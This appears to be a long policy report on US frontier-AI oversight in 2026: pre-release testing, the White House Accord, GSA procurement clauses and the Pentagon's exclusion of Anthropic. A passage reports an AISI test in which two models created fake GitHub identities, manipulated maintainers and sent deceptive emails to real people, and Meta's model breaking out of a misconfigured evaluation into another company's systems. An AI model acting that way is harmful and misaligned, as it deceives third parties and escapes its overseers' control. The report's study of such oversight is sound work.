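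The order doesn't distinguish between closed and open models, so officials chose later to leave out open ones. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that the exclusion will be hard to defend if open models approach the hacking ability of closed ones. Testing before release is more valuable for open models because nobody can recall their weights once people have downloaded them. However, the most capable open models are largely Chinese. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two of them in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

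The government has published no list of participants. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those at the briefing, and Nolan reports that the companies there, which also included Google, agreed to the arrangement. Agreeing requires little of a company until it has a model to hand over. The strongest evidence of a company doing so is for OpenAI, which announced in June that it would take part and then put its Astra model through a government review before releasing it in September. Google said in July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, but that was before the framework existed.

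### Who tests the models, and how

The US government had been testing models before the June order, mainly through CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI also oversees Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a group from several agencies that looks for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, a wider range than the order's hacking benchmark covers. But *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the administration didn't disclose the details of the agreements or what it would do about a bad result. In mid-August, after the framework was supposedly complete, the White House was still deciding what CAISI's parent agency and CISA would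 each do in evaluations.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work with more funding. The British government gave its predecessor, a taskforce founded in 2023, an initial £100 million, whereas Congress allotted CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. AISI had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Like CAISI, it depends on developers for early access.

Neither institute has the legal power to stop a release. They can tell the developer what they found and hope the developer fixes the problem. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which can restrict a model through export controls, so developers have reason to take CAISI's findings seriously.

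A July 2026 AISI evaluation, which Nolan summarised, shows how such tests work and how they can go wrong. AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cybersecurity tasks. It deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off key safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Testers do this to learn what a model can do if someone gets past its protections.

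The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They created fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software there, and sent deceptive emails. AISI said the actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents. Its researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.

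These numbers show that two leading models would deceive real people in pursuit of a task when the tools were available, and that government testers can lose control of a test, much as OpenAI did. AISI is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring. The numbers don't measure how often the models that customers use would do the same, because those versions have the classifiers switched on. Nor do they show that Mythos 5 is more than eight times as likely to misbehave, since they are counts of actions rather than rates, and one chain of behaviour can produce many actions.

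The science of these tests is also immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said that going from single models to systems of many agents adds so many sources of variation that "it's a mess". Failing to find a danger before release is therefore weak evidence of safety, whoever runs the test. Finding a dangerous capability is more informative, because the tester has seen the model demonstrate it.

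The institutes vary in what they publish. AISI disclosed an embarrassing failure of its own. In 2025, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but it needed no one's permission because anyone can download those models. The public would most like to see results for unreleased American models, which developers share in confidence.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

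Whereas the June order puts officials in charge of testing, the Accord leaves it to the companies. The leaders who signed on 29 September were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which attended the August briefing, was not among the signatories. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of checks:

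- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

This goes further than the order in one respect, because it applies during training and deployment as well as before release. The year's worst incidents happened while companies were training or testing their models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the wording about hacking to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

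Outsiders would learn the most from the external audit, but the Accord leaves most of its details undecided. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. Each company hires its own auditor, and NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between developers and evaluators. Outside evaluators also make mistakes. According to Nolan, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems after Irregular, an outside testing firm, misconfigured an evaluation.

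Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the announcement that gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord. Crowell & Moring said the group would deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be about 1 February 2027.

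The task force had begun to follow up by 3 December, when its members met the signatories and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do | What the statement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Who qualifies as an auditor, and who sees its reports |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and stop models entering systems unexpectedly | When the controls must work |
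| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | Who decides what the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What follows if it doesn't meet, or finds a breach |

Companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing what to measure the company against. The board committee could meet on the day the standards take effect, when there would be almost no compliance to review. All four deadlines are for setting up the system, and none requires an auditor to finish an audit or a company to publish one.

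The Accord sets no penalty for signatories that miss a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and the White House's displeasure, and might indirectly face legal trouble. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. A court could also ask why a company that caused harm had done less than it promised. But both would require showing that the company broke a definite promise, which is hard when the company promised only to aim at something.

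The Accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress or a state could later do so by making the audits compulsory and attaching penalties.

### OpenAI's staged release and whether "voluntary" is accurate

The best test of whether companies' cooperation was voluntary came in June 2026, before the framework existed. OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reported that both the company and the administration considered the model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Less than two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department's export order had led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline.

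Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, on Wednesday 24 June. By Friday OpenAI was limiting the model to customers the government had approved. But Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", and the company said in a statement quoted by WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI executives pointed out that the voluntary framework they were supposedly following did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July.

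Legally, this was a request, and OpenAI might have agreed to something like it anyway. The company had reportedly supported the May draft, and within days of the June order it said it would submit its models. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

But the man making inquiries ran the Commerce Department, which had just forced OpenAI's closest rival to withdraw its best products, so he didn't need to threaten anything. If OpenAI had refused, it would have risked Commerce doing the same to GPT-5.6, which was similar in ability to a model the rival had to withdraw. The government is also a large customer, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year. A source told Axios that the August framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces".

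An agreement can reasonably be called voluntary if a company could refuse it without losing anything the government controls. By that standard, the June release was formally voluntary, but doubtfully so in practice. Neither OpenAI's case nor Anthropic's shows what would happen if a developer refused a review. Companies' statements don't settle the question either. In September Altman called the Astra review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He may have meant it, but Lutnick was interviewing him at a G20 event, and OpenAI was days from releasing the model.

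Lawyers drew similar conclusions from the order alone. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it "voluntary in form" but noted how much institutional machinery it creates. Adam Thierer went further and called the August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". That seems too strong, because a licensing agency can refuse a licence, and nothing reported about the framework lets officials refuse a release. The phrase fits the June episode better, since OpenAI couldn't, or at least acted as if it couldn't, sell GPT-5.6 widely until officials were satisfied.

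### Speed, secrecy and enforcement

The case for voluntary cooperation is that nobody yet knows how to test these models well, and an informal scheme can change with each new model. An agency that had written today's tests into a regulation would have to go through notice and comment to replace them. The summer of 2026 gives this argument some support, because the arrangements developed quickly by government standards. In June, companies were improvising ways to keep officials informed. By September, OpenAI had taken its most capable model through a review and had not complained publicly about it, though Altman had reasons to be polite.

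Companies may also be more open with testers who can't punish them. Pilots in the United States report their own mistakes to a confidential system for much the same reason, though that system only supplements binding safety rules.

Clayton has pointed to finance, where regulators worked out risk models together with the industry, but the example is less encouraging than he suggests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators let large banks rely on their own risk models, and many of those models badly underestimated the losses to come. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments as "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but thought they left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

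Secrecy weakens the argument about learning. If only participants know what the government tests for and what it has found, only they can improve. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies that missed the August briefing had to decide whether to join a scheme they had not seen. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, said of the framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

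The government could keep its hacking benchmark classified and still publish how many models it has reviewed, how long each review took and whether the developer changed anything as a result. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether a review made a model safer or only delayed it, and Congress can't learn much from the experiment before deciding whether to make it law.

Enforcement is a harder problem because the voluntary schemes have no penalties, while the officials who run them can impose very large ones under other laws. A signatory that quietly hires a weak auditor may face no consequence, but a company that cooperates fully and quarrels with the administration about something else could lose contracts or foreign customers. Fixed penalties for specified failures would make the first company more careful and give the second some protection, but the administration can't create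 them through voluntary agreements.

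## Government purchasing as a way of setting rules

Unlike a voluntary commitment, a contract lets the government withhold payment, end the agreement or sue if the company breaks its word. Because the executive branch writes its own contracts, presidents have long used purchasing to impose duties beyond those Congress has legislated. From 1965 to January 2025, for example, an executive order required federal contractors to take active steps against employment discrimination. It applied to employers of about a fifth of American workers and covered all their employees, including those who never worked on a government contract. Trump revoked it on his second day back in office.

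### How a purchase becomes a rule

A purchase usually starts with a solicitation, in which an agency describes what it wants and on what terms. A demand in one solicitation affects only that purchase, but it works more like a rule once a standard clause puts it in every contract of a certain type. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, writes such clauses for its contracting officers to insert.

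The company that sells AI to a government agency often doesn't make it. A consulting firm might sell a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's models, for example. Standard clauses address this with "flow-down" terms, which require the main contractor to put the same duties into its subcontracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause from March, would have gone further and made the contractor responsible for any company that "directly or indirectly" supplied the AI, even one that was not its subcontractor. The version GSA adopted in September limits flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data. But The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that contractors are still responsible for models they don't control. The consulting firm would need OpenAI to tell it quickly about security incidents, but OpenAI may see little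 reason to change its terms for one small reseller.

When a government sets contract terms for an AI model, the developer can either make a separate government product or change what all its customers get. A requirement to keep government data apart from other customers' data affects only the government edition. But training a frontier model twice would be very expensive, so a developer required to train its model differently would probably either change it for everyone or try to satisfy the government by adding filters and instructions afterwards. Contract terms about training are therefore more likely to affect the public than terms about data handling.

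Vendors that already have contracts can find new terms hard to refuse. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic joined GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. GSA can send every company on the Schedule the same amendment at once. Contractors would have 60 days to accept the amendment, and GSA could decline to extend the contracts of those that didn't, according to Mondaq's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About To Start* (2026), a commentary on the March draft.

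### The White House memoranda and the "woke AI" order

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, calls such documents "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems, those that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety, and assess their likely effects before using them. Agencies must then monitor the systems and make sure people can intervene. The companion memorandum on purchasing directs agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, to avoid dependence on a single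 vendor, and to prefer American AI. In the White House announcement (2025), a federal technology official blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes," so the administration meant these rules partly to speed up purchases. Both memoranda still underlie federal AI contracts, and GSA's 2026 clause puts parts of the purchasing memorandum into effect.

In July 2025 Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

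In December, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into instructions for buyers:

- Every new solicitation for a language model must include terms on the two principles. Agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending a contract.
- Vendors must supply their acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles.
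- An agency that wants more can ask about the model's standing instructions, content filters, bias tests and any changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. It should avoid demanding the model's weights.
- The contract should let the agency terminate for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

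The minimum paperwork is light because large developers already publish most of it. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum also sets no measure of neutrality, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the vendor would have no agreed test to show that either was wrong.

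### The General Services Administration's clause

GSA published its first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 and a much-revised one on 17 June. It issued the clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The table draws on Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) for the June changes, and on Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* for the September changes.

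| Subject | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The contractor supplies or uses AI | A language model processes government data | The government is buying a product with a language model as a "material feature", and its data goes into or comes out of the model |
| Licence to the government | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of the contract | No reported change in scope |
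| Refusals based on the developer's policies | Forbidden | Ban removed | No reported return of the ban |
| Foreign AI | Forbidden | Contractors must maximise use of American-controlled models | Similar, with exceptions for fully open models |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractors must ensure it | Replaced by "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes the problem | The same | "At any time" |

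Most of these changes favoured vendors, but the wider power to suspend did not. The government can still run its own tests for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said, "Ideological content could mean very different things to different people." Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University whose "Hallelujah" is quoted in the title, thought the edits reflected how unworkable the neutrality requirement was. GSA could not remove the requirement altogether because Trump's order still governs what agencies buy.

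Other duties resemble ordinary data security. Contractors may not use government data to train or improve models unless the contract allows it. They have 72 hours after discovering a security incident that may affect that data to report it, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. They must also warn the government within seven days of a change that materially increases bias or weakens safety guardrails. Congress has not given the public a comparable right to be warned when a developer weakens a model's guardrails.

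The clause is a class deviation, an internal decision by GSA to depart from its own published regulations, although Mondaq's title calls it a final rule. GSA's June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), asked for comments and left open whether a deviation or a formal rulemaking would follow. GSA chose the deviation and says that rulemaking, with another round of comments, will come later. Under a January memo from GSA (2026), a deviation stays in force until the agency rescinds it or adds it to the regulations, so GSA could leave the clause in place for years without completing a rulemaking. In mid-November GSA still planned to add the clause to Schedule contracts through an update called Refresh 34, according to The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026).

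### What "any lawful use" displaces

Developers normally attach usage policies to their models, and these policies may prohibit some kinds of surveillance or weapons work that the law allows. An "any lawful use" term sets the policy aside for a government customer, so only the law limits what the customer can use the model for.

GSA's March draft shows how far such a term can reach. Besides granting the licence, it barred the AI from refusing a task because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but explicitly exempted vendors from having to retrain the model or alter its weights. Models refuse requests partly because of their training and partly because of separate filters and instructions. A vendor could therefore have removed the filters and still had a model that refused some lawful requests, and the draft didn't settle whether that would break the contract.

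The argument for the term is that elected officials and courts, not companies, should decide what a government may do. A military commander also can't wait for a supplier's approval during an operation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) conceded that the standard "may sound reasonable" but expressed "grave concerns" about the draft. The standard protects people only as far as the law does. For example, American agencies can buy a lot of personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much cheaper to search that data for information on particular people. No statute bans autonomous weapons outright, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on them.

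The term protects people better where the law is clear and a court can enforce it. On classified networks, government lawyers often interpret the law in secret, and the people affected may never learn that they have a reason to sue.

### The agreements for classified networks

GSA dropped the term in June, but the Pentagon did not. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic allow its technology to be used for "all lawful purposes", and the dispute led to an order that all federal agencies stop using it.

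Other developers accepted versions of the term. Axios reported in February that xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok models on classified systems for all lawful purposes, and reports of the agreement mentioned no limits specific to xAI. OpenAI announced its own agreement at the end of the month. In April The Information reported that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". In May the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks.

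OpenAI disclosed the most about its terms, though it published only excerpts. The terms let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment in March under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The company also kept some practical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, its own safety systems stay on, and employees with security clearances remain involved.

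The practical controls may matter more than the contract's wording. The weapons limit mostly repeats rules that already bind the Pentagon. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the rules in force at signing, which would protect against later loosening, but outsiders can't confirm this from excerpts. The word "intentionally" also leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental. If OpenAI runs the safety systems itself, however, it can at least block some requests without first resolving a dispute over what the contract means.

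Google's terms look weaker. The Information reported that the contract describes the AI as not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. A description of intended use may not bind the customer.

### Whether a large customer is also a regulator

Defenders of these terms can point out that any customer may decide what to buy, and that a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government, like a private business, may choose its suppliers and set the terms of its purchases.

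Vendors can also bargain. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all objected to parts of the June draft. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the September clause largely adopted that approach. A regulator whose rules the industry had to accept would have had less reason to give way.

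Critics reply that a dominant buyer can use contracts to impose rules that Congress has not enacted or that the Constitution forbids. A statute requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral would probably violate the First Amendment. A purchasing rule could have a similar effect without a vote if it led developers to retrain their models for everyone. In a 2013 case about grants to health organisations, the Supreme Court held that the government may use conditions to define the programme it funds but not to control what recipients say outside it. By that reasoning, the government has a stronger legal case for dictating how an agency's own chatbot answers than for dictating how a developer trains a model for the public.

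A buyer's leverage depends partly on how much it spends, and direct federal spending is small compared with the leading developers' revenue. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If OpenAI had received the full amount in one year, it would have equalled about 1% of the more than $20 billion in annualised revenue the company reported for 2025. Civilian agencies paid almost nothing at first. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 until 31 October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini.

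Those prices are now rising. Anthropic replaced its $1 offer with a 40% discount on usage, and OpenAI offers 50% off for 27 months. Anthropic estimated that its discounts would save governments, including state and local ones, $1 billion (The Vanguard USA, *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov*, 2026). If a 40% discount saves them $1 billion, they would still pay $1.5 billion. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Even if governments paid the full $1.5 billion in one year, it would be only about 2% of that revenue.

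| Government revenue | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $200m, the most the 2025 Pentagon contract could pay OpenAI | OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2025, over $20bn | At most 1% |
| $200m, the same maximum for Anthropic | Anthropic's annualised revenue in July 2026, over $65bn | About 0.3% |
| $1.5bn, implied by Anthropic's estimate of savings | The same | About 2% |

On these figures, the leading developers could afford to lose the government as a direct customer. Other companies depend more on government business. Palantir earns a large part of its revenue from the US government, and xAI merged in February 2026 with SpaceX, a major contractor to NASA and the Pentagon. The government also has more influence over the leading developers than direct sales suggest, because it can tell its contractors which models they may use on government work and has regulatory powers that no private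 customer has.

Competition between developers gives the Pentagon more power than its spending suggests. It is the only American buyer of AI for classified military operations, and several developers can supply it. When Anthropic insisted on its limits, the Pentagon could turn to rivals that accepted broader terms. A developer that refuses those terms may therefore keep to its own principles without changing what the military can do, unless its model is much better than the alternatives or its competitors refuse too.

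Purchasing also produces less consistent rules than a statute would. In late October 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, GSA was expanding its agreement with the company, and the Department of Health and Human Services had just announced plans to buy Claude models without a competition.

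## How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supplier

If a supplier refuses a government's terms, the government can end the contract and buy from someone else. The Pentagon went further in March 2026, when it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning that the company's products could endanger national security systems, and told defence contractors not to use them in Pentagon work. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other, and the loss keeps the exclusion in force.

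### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

The two sides agree on most of the events, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

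Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers, allowing uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But those terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei argued in emails that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

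On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might compel it to supply Claude. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

### The president's directive and the March designations

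President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from renting computers to Anthropic.

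Agencies began to comply that day, including some with no role in national security, such as the housing finance regulator. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with concerns about the consequences.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the reasons for excluding Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March. According to *ICYMI*, a client note from the law firm Wiley, Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, dated the day before, each invoking a different statute. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the ban into contracts.

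Anthropic sued on 9 March. In its petition to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) called the Pentagon's actions "a pretextual form of retaliation". In the other case, Judge Lin suspended the president's directive, Hegseth's ban and one of the two designations on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation on 8 April. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI while the United States was at war with Iran. They weighed this against what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Defence contractors could therefore use Claude for other customers but not in their work for the Pentagon, MeriTalk reported.

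Anthropic asked the Pentagon on 17 April to withdraw the designation. The Pentagon reaffirmed it on 3 June, and Anthropic challenged that decision too (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The D.C. Circuit joined the two petitions, so its ruling covers Nos. 26-1049 and 26-1162.

### The two statutes

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks, according to Lawfare. The law lets the Secretary keep a dangerous supplier out of the military's most sensitive computer systems. The Pentagon also used 41 U.S.C. § 4713, a section of the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

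| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Findings in writing | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
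| The company's chance to object | None required by the statute before the decision | Notice and 30 days to reply, which an agency can postpone if national security is urgent |
| Notice to Congress | Required | Required, but an agency can postpone it in urgent cases |
| Scope | National security systems, and technology bought for them | An agency's information technology purchases more generally |
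| Court of review | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Neither statute gave Hegseth the power he claimed on 27 February. Section 3252 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from covered systems, but Lin found nothing in it that lets him stop defence contractors from dealing with that supplier in unrelated business. FASCSA applies to more of the Pentagon's purchases but doesn't cover a contractor's work for other customers either.

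### What a contractor has to do

Two standard clauses in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, apply FASCSA orders to contractors. Under FAR 52.204-29, a bidder states, after a reasonable inquiry, that it will not supply or use anything an applicable order prohibits, or discloses what it would use. Once the contract is running, FAR 52.204-30 forbids the contractor to provide or use prohibited products "as part of the performance of the contract". This clause also applies to subcontractors.

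Suppose a small software firm is a subcontractor on an Air Force contract and makes a program for scheduling aircraft repairs, a version of which it also sells to airlines. If an order against Anthropic applies to the contract, the firm has to sort its uses of Claude roughly as follows.

| How the firm uses Claude | Whether the ban applies |
|---|---|
| The Air Force program sends mechanics' notes to Claude for a summary | Yes, because the Air Force receives a product that depends on Claude |
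| Programmers write the Air Force version with Claude's help | Very probably, because they use Claude to perform the contract |
| The firm's accounting software has Claude built in | Unclear |
| The airline version uses Claude | No, if the firm keeps it separate from the Air Force work |

The firm tells the main contractor about the first two uses. The main contractor then has three business days to report them to the Pentagon, and ten more to describe what it has done about them. The firm replaces Claude in both places or seeks a waiver. The main contractor must also check a government website for new orders at least every three months.

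The Air Force version may also contain code that Claude wrote before March. Trade associations told Lin's court that contractors had no clear guidance about such work.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the clauses apply. The clauses refer to a "FASCSA order", a formal order under a different section of the Act from the one Hegseth used. When Wiley wrote in spring 2026, the government had issued no such order against Anthropic. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, published in October, advised contractors to treat "the Anthropic FASCSA order" as an active requirement. Even if the clauses don't apply, a contractor may still be bound, because contracting officers can write Anthropic's exclusion into an individual contract.

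National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that contractors across the industry have also been asked to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. If the software firm signed a blanket certificate, it could be false because of the firm's accounting software. A careful firm would certify only what it uses for the Air Force, but a more cautious one might stop using Claude altogether, as National Law Review expects some contractors to do. It would then be doing part of what Hegseth's post demanded, although neither statute requires it to.

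### Whether a supply chain risk requires malice

In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, which refers to an "adversary" and to sabotage. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions had described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its limits openly and enforced them through a contract. Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, which it conceded, and that the record did not describe any less intrusive measure it had considered.

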